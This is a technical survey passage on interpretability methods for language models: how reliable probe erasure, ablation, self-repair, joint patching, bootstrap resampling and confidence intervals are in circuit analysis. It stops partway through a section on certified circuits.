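Researchers often test whether a model needs some information by training a probe for it, removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether performance drops. Whether it drops or not, their conclusion assumes that the removal erased the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this assumption by training a new probe on the activations after the removal. The new probe was as accurate as the old one in nearly every case. For a transformer tracking how deeply brackets are nested, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. For Mamba, a recurrent network, tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988.

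Jiang's explanation uses a two-coordinate example. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still recover y. Performance collapses if later layers use the first copy, but doesn't change if they use the second. The information is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

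A stronger test removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe, removes that direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Because removing many directions is harmful in itself, Jiang compared the result with removing a random subspace of the same size. The experiments covered odd-or-even counting and combining permutations in five kinds of small network. Removing one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which made the representations look irrelevant. Removing the full set showed that they were essential, eliminating 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 3.9%.

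The comparison with random subspaces is less useful when the removed dimensions make up most of the layer. On the bracket task, Jiang removed 100 of 128 dimensions, and removing random subspaces of that size reduced performance by 31–64%. With 32 dimensions, removing the probe's directions reduced the transformer's performance by 83%, while removing random ones reduced it by 4%, which is much easier to interpret.

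How the direction is chosen also matters. Cho and colleagues used an erasure method that searches for the direction whose removal most impairs a linear probe. In five models, removing it lowered the detection of correct answers to chance. They describe this result as showing necessity, but it concerns what a probe can detect after the removal, not whether the model's own answers change.

In one of Jiang's runs with Mamba, removing 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, and the model solved the task as well as before. This is much better evidence that the model didn't need the linear form of the information at that layer than finding that removing a single direction had no effect. Even complete linear erasure leaves some doubt, though, since information can survive in a form that only a nonlinear probe could detect.

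## Intervening on several components at once

Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, even though these heads copy the right name into the output. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of the eight Backup Name Movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. An effect measured on one component can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of changing several at once.

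### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for this behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers recompute.

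For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also disrupts any later layer that uses the output. Two changes in later layers explained the gap. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less than before. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later response explained 92% of the variance.

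Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 has backup heads because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They measure

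self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in the later layers of several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, from restoring almost none of the lost logit to raising the correct logit above its original value. Because of this variation, no fixed correction factor can turn an ablation result into the head's direct effect.

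### What changes after an ablation

Part of the repair involves no other component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the division enlarges everything that is left. If S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

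If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or MLP layer has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but describe this figure as a rough indication.

A second cause is that ablating a component can also remove a later component's opposition to it. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often did much of the repair, but the neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

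The third cause is backup in the ordinary sense, where another component supplies what the ablated one no longer does. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the three causes for heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. When ten of these heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, backup accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. Compensation also appeared when the heads remained active but their weights were stored at low precision, so it isn't specific to ablation.

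Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that components wait in reserve. They propose that the components that seem to switch on after an ablation were already opposing the ablated one in the intact model. To test this, they varied the strength λ of a true-or-false signal in one or two neurons, from +1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and fitted

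contribution of a later component = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and a negative γ means the component opposes the signal. A component that switched on only after the signal was lost would give a flat line followed by a rise. Across four models, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ±½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the test could reach in the Mary and John circuit followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

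The evidence favours a gradual response over a sudden switch, at least for these components. Most of it comes from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The response also levelled off beyond λ = −1. Gong and colleagues' results also fit a gradual response, since the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and contributed more as more Name Movers were removed.

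Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda do. The difference may come from the interventions, because removing a signal usually shrinks the residual stream and reversing it doesn't necessarily do so. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed on the Mary and John task, the backups' effect still grew about 80% as much as it did when the factors could vary.

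Freezing also shows how much of the behaviour that survives an ablation depends on other components' response to it. After removing the Name Movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

### Redundancy without self-repair

Patching and ablation can disagree even when no other component responds. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model that adds up its components' contributions and answers according to the sign of the total. If a component has activation α and its contribution to the score is βα, then

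change from patching = β(α on the donor prompt − α on the current prompt)

change from ablating = −β(α on the current prompt)

Patching depends on the contrast between two prompts, while ablation depends on the activation's level on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other.

Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 on the current prompt and +1 on the donor prompt. A positive total means "Mary" and a negative total means "John".

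| Run | First component | Second component | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | John |
| Donor prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Mary |
| Patch the first | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Mary |
| Ablate the first | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | John |

Patching either component flips the answer, but ablating either one does not. An experimenter who only patched would call each component decisive, while one who only ablated and counted flipped answers would call each dispensable. Ablating either component does change the total logit difference, from −1.0 to −0.5, so recording that difference as well as the answer would reveal an effect.

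The effects of real components don't simply add. An MLP layer takes the output of the heads in its own layer as input, so ablating a head also changes the MLP's contribution. Khemais measured this interaction in small transformers trained on a synthetic task. Across 39 ablations, the additive model's predictions tended to get worse as the interaction grew (rank correlation −0.83). An apparent threshold between good and bad predictions in the first 14 ablations did not hold in the other 25.

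### Why single patches visit only two lines

Kadu and colleagues ask which interactions a set of patches could detect in principle. Suppose component A feeds component B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. Their joint state is then a point on a plane. Suppose also that both outputs are 0 in the clean run, and that B recomputes its output as b = a unless it is patched. Patching B leaves A at 0, so the state moves along the vertical line a = 0. Patching A changes both outputs, so the state moves along the diagonal b = a. Single patches can therefore reach only states on these two lines.

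Each cell below is a joint state, and the number is the value of a(b − a) there.

| | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | 0 (patch B) | 1 | 0 (patch A) |
| b = 1 | 0 (patch B) | 0 (patch A) | −2 |
| b = 0 | 0 (clean run) | −1 | −4 |

The expression is zero in every cell that a single patch reaches, so adding any multiple of it to an account of how the output depends on a and b does not change the account's predictions for single patches. The original and modified accounts make different predictions only in the four unlabelled cells, and reaching those cells requires controlling both components at once.

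The number of such hidden terms grows with the number of components. A cubic in two variables has ten coefficients. When the connection is affine, meaning that b is a multiple of a plus a constant, the two lines determine seven combinations of these coefficients and leave three dimensions, or 30%, undetermined. With five components, a cubic has 56 coefficients and single patches determine only 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined. These shares are exact for affine connections. If the connection is a normalisation, the simplest hidden term has degree five. For the softmax and gated connections that Kadu and colleagues analysed, no polynomial term is hidden.

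In trained models the states scatter around the lines, so no cubic interaction is completely hidden, but some are hard to detect. Kadu and colleagues recorded 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each run they used only the recorded states to compute the term that an affine connection would hide. The mean square of this term was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching in 171 of the 185 runs. Random directions can also reach ratios near ten, but the predicted term had a higher ratio than 95% of them in 180 runs.

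These ratios describe how visible an interaction would be if the models contained one, not whether they do. Kadu and colleagues also chose the analysis after inspecting the runs, many of which share prompts. When only the single patches extended past the donor's value (interpolation coefficient α above 1) or away from it (α below 0), joint patching seemed to constrain at least one term less well than single patching in 105 runs. Matching the ranges reduced the count to 9 runs.

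### The four-point contrast

Measuring an interaction directly takes four readouts: one with both components at their clean outputs, one for each component changed while the other is held at its clean output, and one with both changed. In the table, a₀ and b₀ are the clean outputs, a₁ and b₁ are the replacements, and the logit differences are made up.

| | B clean (b₀) | B replaced (b₁) | Effect of replacing B |
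|---|---|---|---|
| A clean (a₀) | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| A replaced (a₁) | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

The contrast is B's effect after the change to A minus its effect before:

contrast = [y(a₁, b₁) − y(a₁, b₀)] − [y(a₀, b₁) − y(a₀, b₀)] = −0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.4

Replacing A alone lowers the readout from 3.0 to 2.0, and changing B alone lowers it to 2.5. If the two effects added, changing both would give 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, but the actual readout is 1.9. Once A is replaced, changing B lowers the readout by only 0.1 instead of 0.5, so −0.5 would be a misleading figure for B's effect in any account where A also changes.

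Ordinary patching provides only the top row. Measuring the 2.0 in the bottom row requires holding B at its clean output while A changes, but an ordinary patch of A lets B recompute. Testing each pair of replacements therefore takes two extra readouts.

A zero contrast means the effects add, but it doesn't rule out redundancy. In the earlier two-component example, the contrast is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 0, although patching and ablation gave different answers.

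### Does the Name Mover's effect carry over?

Kadu and colleagues applied the contrast to GPT-2 small, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. They paired four S-Inhibition heads with three Name Movers on three prompts, and kept 31 of the 36 runs. Each run covered 256 joint states. In the median run, the typical contrast (its root mean square over those states) was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Reusing the Name Mover's effect after changing an S-Inhibition head would therefore usually introduce very little error. The error could be larger in individual states, since the largest contrast in the median run was 17.4% of the typical effect.

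They then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates. Each template's median contrast had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect across the tested strengths. All eight templates met both criteria. The first was easy to meet because 0.10 logits is more than ten times the contrast seen in the first experiment. The second is more informative, and the template medians were between 0.52% and 0.88%. But the full range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so the 1% limit is roughly 6.5% of a typical effect.

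Kadu and colleagues repeated the test with four early heads that have no known role in the task, to see whether the published pairs interact more than arbitrary ones, but the comparison remains unresolved. Most of the control contrasts were too close to rounding error to measure reliably. Only 111 of 268 exceeded ten times that error, compared with all 281 for the published pairs. The study's registered rule required every criterion to pass, so the researchers still classify the overall finding as exploratory. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8.

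The test also fixes the Name Mover's output. In the published circuit, S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, which changes their output. The small contrast is compatible with that mechanism, because it shows only that a given Name Mover output has nearly the same effect whether or not the S-Inhibition head has changed.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the four-point formula using a clean sentence and one with three different names, treating head 9.9, one of the same Name Movers, as one component and the rest of the model as the other. Restoring 9.9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The contrast is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, almost as large in magnitude as the bigger effect. The effect of 9.9 can therefore be stable when one earlier head changes but not when the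 whole context does.

Groups of heads also interact strongly. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with those from the corrupted sentence lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact (replacing their outputs lowers the logit difference by 1.44), but they push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit's outputs have been replaced. Measuring those heads only in the intact model would therefore give the wrong direction for their effect after the circuit is replaced.

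### When a joint test is worth its cost

Researchers need to test components jointly if they assume a measured effect still holds after another component changes, add up the effects of several components, or conclude that a component is unnecessary because ablating it did little. They don't need a joint test for a claim about one intervention in an otherwise unchanged model. Developers who plan to remove several components together should test removing them all at once.

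Testing every pair takes many runs. The circuit's 26 heads form 325 pairs, and all 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296, each with many possible replacement values. Comparing noising with denoising is a quicker first step. It takes two patched runs per component, plus one clean and one corrupted run shared by all components. The difference between the two effects is the component's interaction with everything else. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this interaction tends to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar, or when the rest of the network responds almost linearly. When they only swapped the two names in the Mary and John sentences, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads similarly (rank correlation 0.919). With three different names, the correlation fell to 0.509. A small gap on closely matched prompts therefore may not stay small on prompts that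 differ more.

Gong and colleagues' search for backups ranks candidates by how much their ablation effect grows. It takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs. On eight other models, adding the selected heads to circuits for copying repeated text made the circuits more complete than adding random heads did. On five of the eight, the selected heads also did better than a stronger control, the model's own next-ranked copying heads.

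The four-point contrast is best kept for the few pairs of components on which a claim depends. It can still miss an interaction among three or more components. If a backup became active only after all three Name Movers were removed, its contrast with each one separately would be zero, and only removing all three would reveal it.

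## Measuring variation within one set of prompts

The noise floor is how much a result changes when researchers draw another sample of the same kind of prompts and change nothing else. Anyone comparing two strengths or two prompt sets needs to know the noise floor first, because a difference smaller than that is no evidence that the strength or the prompts matter.

Suppose a search finds one circuit with weak noise and another with strong noise, and their edge overlap is 0.65. If two samples of prompts at the same noise level give circuits with an overlap of 0.67, changing the noise strength has added almost no variation, but if they give an overlap of 0.95, the noise strength probably does affect the circuit. The samples have to be the same size in both comparisons, since circuits found from smaller samples vary more.

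### How much effects vary from prompt to prompt

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with attribution patching, which estimates the effect from gradients. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it only in GPT-2 small, on the Mary and John task and a task where the model completes a range of years.

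The standard deviation measures how much an effect varies from prompt to prompt. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average effect, and equals the standard deviation divided by √n for n independent prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. A connection's average effect can therefore be estimated precisely even when its effect varies widely between prompts.

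Circuit searches make this uncertainty more visible because they turn a score into a yes-or-no decision. In a made-up example, a search keeps every connection whose average score is above 0.50, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05, so a connection with a true average of 1.00 is ten standard errors above the cutoff and always stays in. A connection with a true average of 0.52 falls below the cutoff in about a third of samples of 100 prompts and about a tenth of samples of 1,000.

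### The bootstrap

The most direct way to measure the noise floor is to draw many fresh samples of prompts and repeat the study on each. When fresh prompts aren't available, the bootstrap imitates them by resampling the prompts already in hand:

1. Start with the study's n prompts, keeping each clean prompt together with its corrupted partner.
2. Draw n prompts from this set at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts then appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
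3. Repeat the whole analysis on the new set. For a circuit, this includes the search as well as the final score.
4. Do this many times. Méloux and colleagues used 100 resamples.
5. For a score, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as a 95% interval. For a circuit, compute the edge overlap of every pair of results and average them. With 100 circuits there are 4,950 pairs.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliably language models answer questions, computes its intervals from 1,000 resamples. When it compares two versions of a question, it resamples the results for both versions together, so each question's two results stay paired. It notes that the intervals don't cover how a figure would change with other models, datasets or families of prompts. Similarly, resampling sentences from 15 templates gives no information about what the result would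 be on a sixteenth.

Bootstrap intervals come out far too narrow if the bootstrap standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of resamples, because that standard deviation is already an estimate of the standard error. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) does this with the standard deviation of each connection's average score across resamples, in order to keep only connections whose scores have a consistent sign. Suppose a connection's average score is 0.10 and its bootstrap standard deviation is also 0.10. The 95% interval is roughly −0.10 to 0.30, so the sign is uncertain. With 100 resamples, the extra division shrinks the interval to roughly 0.08 to 0.12. More resamples would narrow it further, even with no new prompts. The rule may still be useful for ranking connections, but it doesn't give a confidence interval for a connection's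 effect.

### How much circuits change

Méloux and colleagues resampled the data for three tasks and searched for a circuit each time with EAP-IG, the method based on integrated gradients. They also repeated the search on new datasets from the same generators. The table gives the average edge overlap between circuits.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 0.67 | 0.88 |
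| Llama-3.2-1B, Mary and John | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, year ranges | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| All models and tasks | 0.561 | 0.790 |

Edge overlap is lower than the share of connections that two partly matching circuits of equal size have in common. An overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their connections, and an overlap of 0.67 means about 80%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its bootstrap overlap is above 0.8. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small passed, with an overlap of 1.00. That circuit had a single connection, so partial overlap was hardly possible.

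The difference between the two columns is hard to explain. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust, but new datasets contain sampling noise too. If both methods use the same number of prompts, an average score should vary by about the same amount under either. The circuits also differed in quality. In Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary and John task, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model's output on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. The two experiments may therefore have differed in something else, such as the number of prompts. A noise floor should come from the same procedure as the comparison it is used for. For example, the overlap of 0.89 for circuits from paraphrased sentences in GPT-2 small is hard to interpret without the 0.88 for new datasets.

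The high disagreement also weakens the conclusion that circuits are less stable in larger models, because some of the low overlaps in Llama come from circuits that didn't reproduce the model's behaviour. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much more stable circuits for processing whether something is alive. Searches on three samples gave overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0 in GPT-2 and in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the circuits reached the same faithfulness at the same size.

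*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that in image-recognition transformers, the overlap between repeated searches rose steadily with the number of images. Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable.

Low overlap doesn't always matter for how the circuit is used. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built steering vectors from circuits in Gemma-2-2B and repeated the process on two samples of examples. For reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the circuits' edge overlap was only 0.58, but the steering vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors average over many features, so exchanging a few connections hardly changes them. A claim about the vector can therefore hold across samples even when the particular connections differ.

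### Reducing the variation with conductance

Part of the variation comes from how a search estimates effects. Wu and colleagues proposed scoring connections by conductance and compared this method with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, searched for a circuit using each sample, and averaged the six pairwise overlaps between the circuits. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes.

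Conductance matched or beat EAP-IG on overlap, with comparable faithfulness. The faithfulness check matters because a search that always returned the same connections would score perfectly on overlap. Wu and colleagues report the results as curves for each model, task and template, and give no overall number for the improvement.

These overlaps aren't comparable with those in the table above because Wu and colleagues searched each template separately, which removes variation caused by mixing templates, and used circuits of different sizes. Conductance makes the estimates less noisy, but researchers who use it still have to measure the noise floor in their own study.

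### Dividing before or after averaging

Variation between prompts also affects the faithfulness score itself. Consider three made-up prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 2.70 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.73 |
| Faithfulness | 90% | 90% | 1,000% | 393% |

Dividing the average for the circuit by the average for the full model gives 2.73 / 2.70 = 101%. Averaging the three percentages gives 393%. The first method is a weighted average of the percentages, with each prompt weighted by the full model's logit difference. The third prompt therefore has a weight of 0.1 out of 8.1, compared with one third in the second method.

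Neither figure describes the circuit well. The circuit falls 0.4 short on two prompts and overshoots by 0.9 on the third, so the errors nearly cancel and give 101%. The 393% is so high almost entirely because the circuit's score on the third prompt is divided by 0.1. If the circuit had scored 0.5 on that prompt, its error would have been 0.4, the same size as on the other two, but its faithfulness there would still have been 500%.

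### Whether the spread is a fault in the circuit

Miller and colleagues found that scores varied very widely across prompts when they tested the published Mary and John circuit. Scores for the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They interpret this as a fault in the circuit, which matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They think a good circuit's scores should have low variance as well as a good average. Otherwise its parts may have been chosen, in effect, so that very high and very low scores balance out.

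Wu and colleagues consider the spread mostly benign. They first tested whether it arises because one circuit is used for many prompts. In GPT-2 small, on a verb-agreement task, they searched for a separate circuit of about 826 connections for each prompt. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of faithfulness from 1. They defined faithfulness as the change in the circuit's output from the corrupted to the clean prompt, divided by the same change in the full model. Most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20, so sharing a circuit can't be the main cause. For that prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with only 31 connections and rose to around 80 at some larger size, although a larger circuit would normally be expected to match the model better.

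They then compared each prompt's unfaithfulness with its denominator, the change in the full model's output. The extreme scores occurred on prompts with a denominator close to zero. The raw gap between the circuit and the full model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others. The pattern held for most templates of three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, although it was often too weak to detect where nearly all prompts had low unfaithfulness.

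Small denominators are only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that when the model's overall response is weaker, the most important connections lose a larger share of their contribution than the minor ones do. They call this selective contribution scaling. Suppose that on a strong prompt the circuit's connections contribute 3.6 and all others 0.4, so the circuit supplies 90% of the total. On a weak prompt the contributions might be 0.1 and 0.3. The circuit then supplies only 25% of the total, even though its error has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.3.

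This evidence shows that an extreme percentage is a poor sign of a large error in the output. Wu and colleagues tested circuits from their own searches, so their results don't show that the published Mary and John circuit is accurate on ordinary prompts. On the original sentences, GPT-2 small almost always gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name, and the average gap is wide, so denominators near zero are probably rare. Such denominators can explain the outliers, but probably not the 50-point range among the middle half. Miller and colleagues are right that an average can hide errors that cancel, but their percentages don't show how large those errors are in logits.

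Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the averages, both because circuit searches also average scores over prompts and because this gives less weight to prompts with weak responses. But it allows the cancellation that worries Miller and colleagues. One remedy is to average the absolute errors before dividing. In the example, the errors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 average 0.57, which is 21% of the full model's average. A scatter plot of the circuit's logit difference against the full model's, with one point per prompt, would show whether the errors are concentrated in prompts where the model has little preference.

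### Confidence intervals for a fixed number of prompts

The bootstrap is approximate and can be unreliable with few prompts. If every score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that holds for any sample size and any distribution of scores. Asiaee applies it to interventions. For n independent draws, the observed average is within

half-width = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for n gives the number of prompts needed for a half-width of ε:

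n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a 95% interval, δ is 0.05. A half-width of 0.05 requires 3.689 / 0.005 = 738 prompts, and halving the half-width requires four times as many.

The formula allows for the most variable scores possible, so it requires more prompts than necessary when scores vary little. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual approximation of 1.96 standard errors gives a half-width of 0.05 with about 62 prompts. That approximation is reasonable for large samples whose size the researcher fixed in advance.

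Logit differences have no upper or lower limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them directly. Asiaee therefore uses clipped recovery. Clipping removes the extreme ratios, but it changes what the average measures, because a patch that overshoots the clean output by a factor of ten counts as a perfect recovery.

### Checking results while they come in

These intervals assume that the researcher chose n before seeing any results. But people often look after 100 prompts, then after 200, and stop when the result looks convincing. Each look is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold, so the real error rate is higher than 5%.

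A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true average at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The researcher can then check as often as they like and stop at any time. The simplest construction divides the allowed error among the sample sizes. Asiaee gives sample size n the share

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

and uses it in Hoeffding's formula. The shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The price is a wider interval. At 738 prompts the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and it takes about 4,200 prompts to reach 0.05.

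Betting intervals are much narrower when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. After each score Y, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen from earlier scores only. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For a 95% interval, 1/δ is 20. The interval contains every m for which the capital is still below 20.

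Suppose every prompt has a recovery of 0.97, and the gambler always uses λ = 0.5, the largest bet Asiaee allows. With m = 0.95, each prompt multiplies the capital by 1.01, so the capital passes 20 after 302 prompts. With m = 0.90, the factor is 1.035, and the capital passes 20 after 88 prompts. Real tests take somewhat longer because scores vary and the bets start small.

Asiaee applied both methods to sets of heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. A set is certified at 0.95 once the lower end of the interval for its average recovery reaches 0.95. The table gives the number of samples needed, up to a limit of 2,000.

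| Heads restored | Average recovery | At least 0.90, Hoeffding | At least 0.90, betting | At least 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | not reached | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Betting intervals certified the 13-head circuit at 0.95 after 357 samples. With the Hoeffding sequence, no set reached 0.95 within 2,000 samples, and the formula implies that a set with a recovery of 0.972 would need about 25,000. Both methods used the same data, so a circuit can fail certification because the interval is too wide, even if the circuit is good.

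Asiaee also tested whether the intervals remain reliable when they are checked repeatedly and used to decide when to stop sampling. Each of 500 runs on the digit classifier automatically checked the interval after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of runs, and the Hoeffding intervals contained it in all runs.

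Certification concerns the average clipped recovery over this prompt distribution. An average of 0.95 could come from full recovery on 95% of prompts and none on the rest. The three Name Movers alone also passed at 0.95, although they are only part of the circuit. As Asiaee says, the method tests how well an effect has been estimated, not whether the explanation is right.

### Searching for failures

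A tester looking for weaknesses may sample more of the interventions that have already caused failures. A plain average would then overstate the failure rate. Asiaee corrects this by drawing only a share α of the interventions from the targeted rule and the rest from the original distribution Π. Asiaee then weights each result by how likely its intervention was under Π, divided by how likely it was under the mixture. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which keeps a single unusual result from dominating the average.

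The correction keeps the average unbiased, but targeted sampling needed more samples than ordinary sampling in Asiaee's tests. To show that one reduced network's agreement with the original was below 0.70, ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 samples, and a targeted rule that learned from past failures needed 118. To show that another network's agreement was at least 0.90, ordinary sampling needed 1,217 and the targeted rule needed 3,800. With only five runs for each, the exact ratios are uncertain.

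### Comparing two results and scanning many

A researcher who runs two strengths or two circuits on the same prompts can analyse the difference in scores for each prompt. Hard prompts tend to lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variation. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.2 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.09. If each strength or circuit had its own set of prompts, that standard deviation would be 0.28, and the same precision would take ten times as many prompts in each set.

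Asiaee compared merging units in the digit classifier with removing them at random and found a paired difference in agreement of 0.033. The betting interval (half-width 0.016) excluded zero, but the Hoeffding interval (half-width 0.067) did not. On the Mary and John task, the betting intervals for 3 and 13 heads have half-widths of about 0.005 and overlap slightly. The overlap doesn't settle whether the two sets of heads differ, but a paired comparison on the same sentences could.

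Two prompt sets can be paired only if their prompts match one to one, for example if the same names and objects fill two different templates. Otherwise, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages includes the full uncertainty of both averages.

If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads gets its own 95% interval, about seven intervals will miss the true value by chance. The heads with the largest measured effects are also the most likely to have been overestimated by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing δ by the number of tests. With 144 tests, Hoeffding's formula then requires 1,732 prompts for a half-width of 0.05, compared with 738 for a single test. Another option is to use one sample to choose a few promising heads and a fresh sample to measure them, which requires a correction only for those few.

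### Certified circuits

A confidence interval describes the score of a given circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the choice of components instead. Their method wraps around any search algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset independently with probability p.
2. Run the search on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this with 1,000 random deletions and count how often the search includes each component.
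4. Certify a component as in the circuit if its inclusion rate is above a threshold τ, and as out if its exclusion rate is above τ. If neither is, abstain and leave the component out of the final circuit.

The decisions use confidence bounds on these rates, with an overall confidence of 99.9%. The method then guarantees stability when someone changes up to r prompts, by adding, removing or replacing them:

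r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

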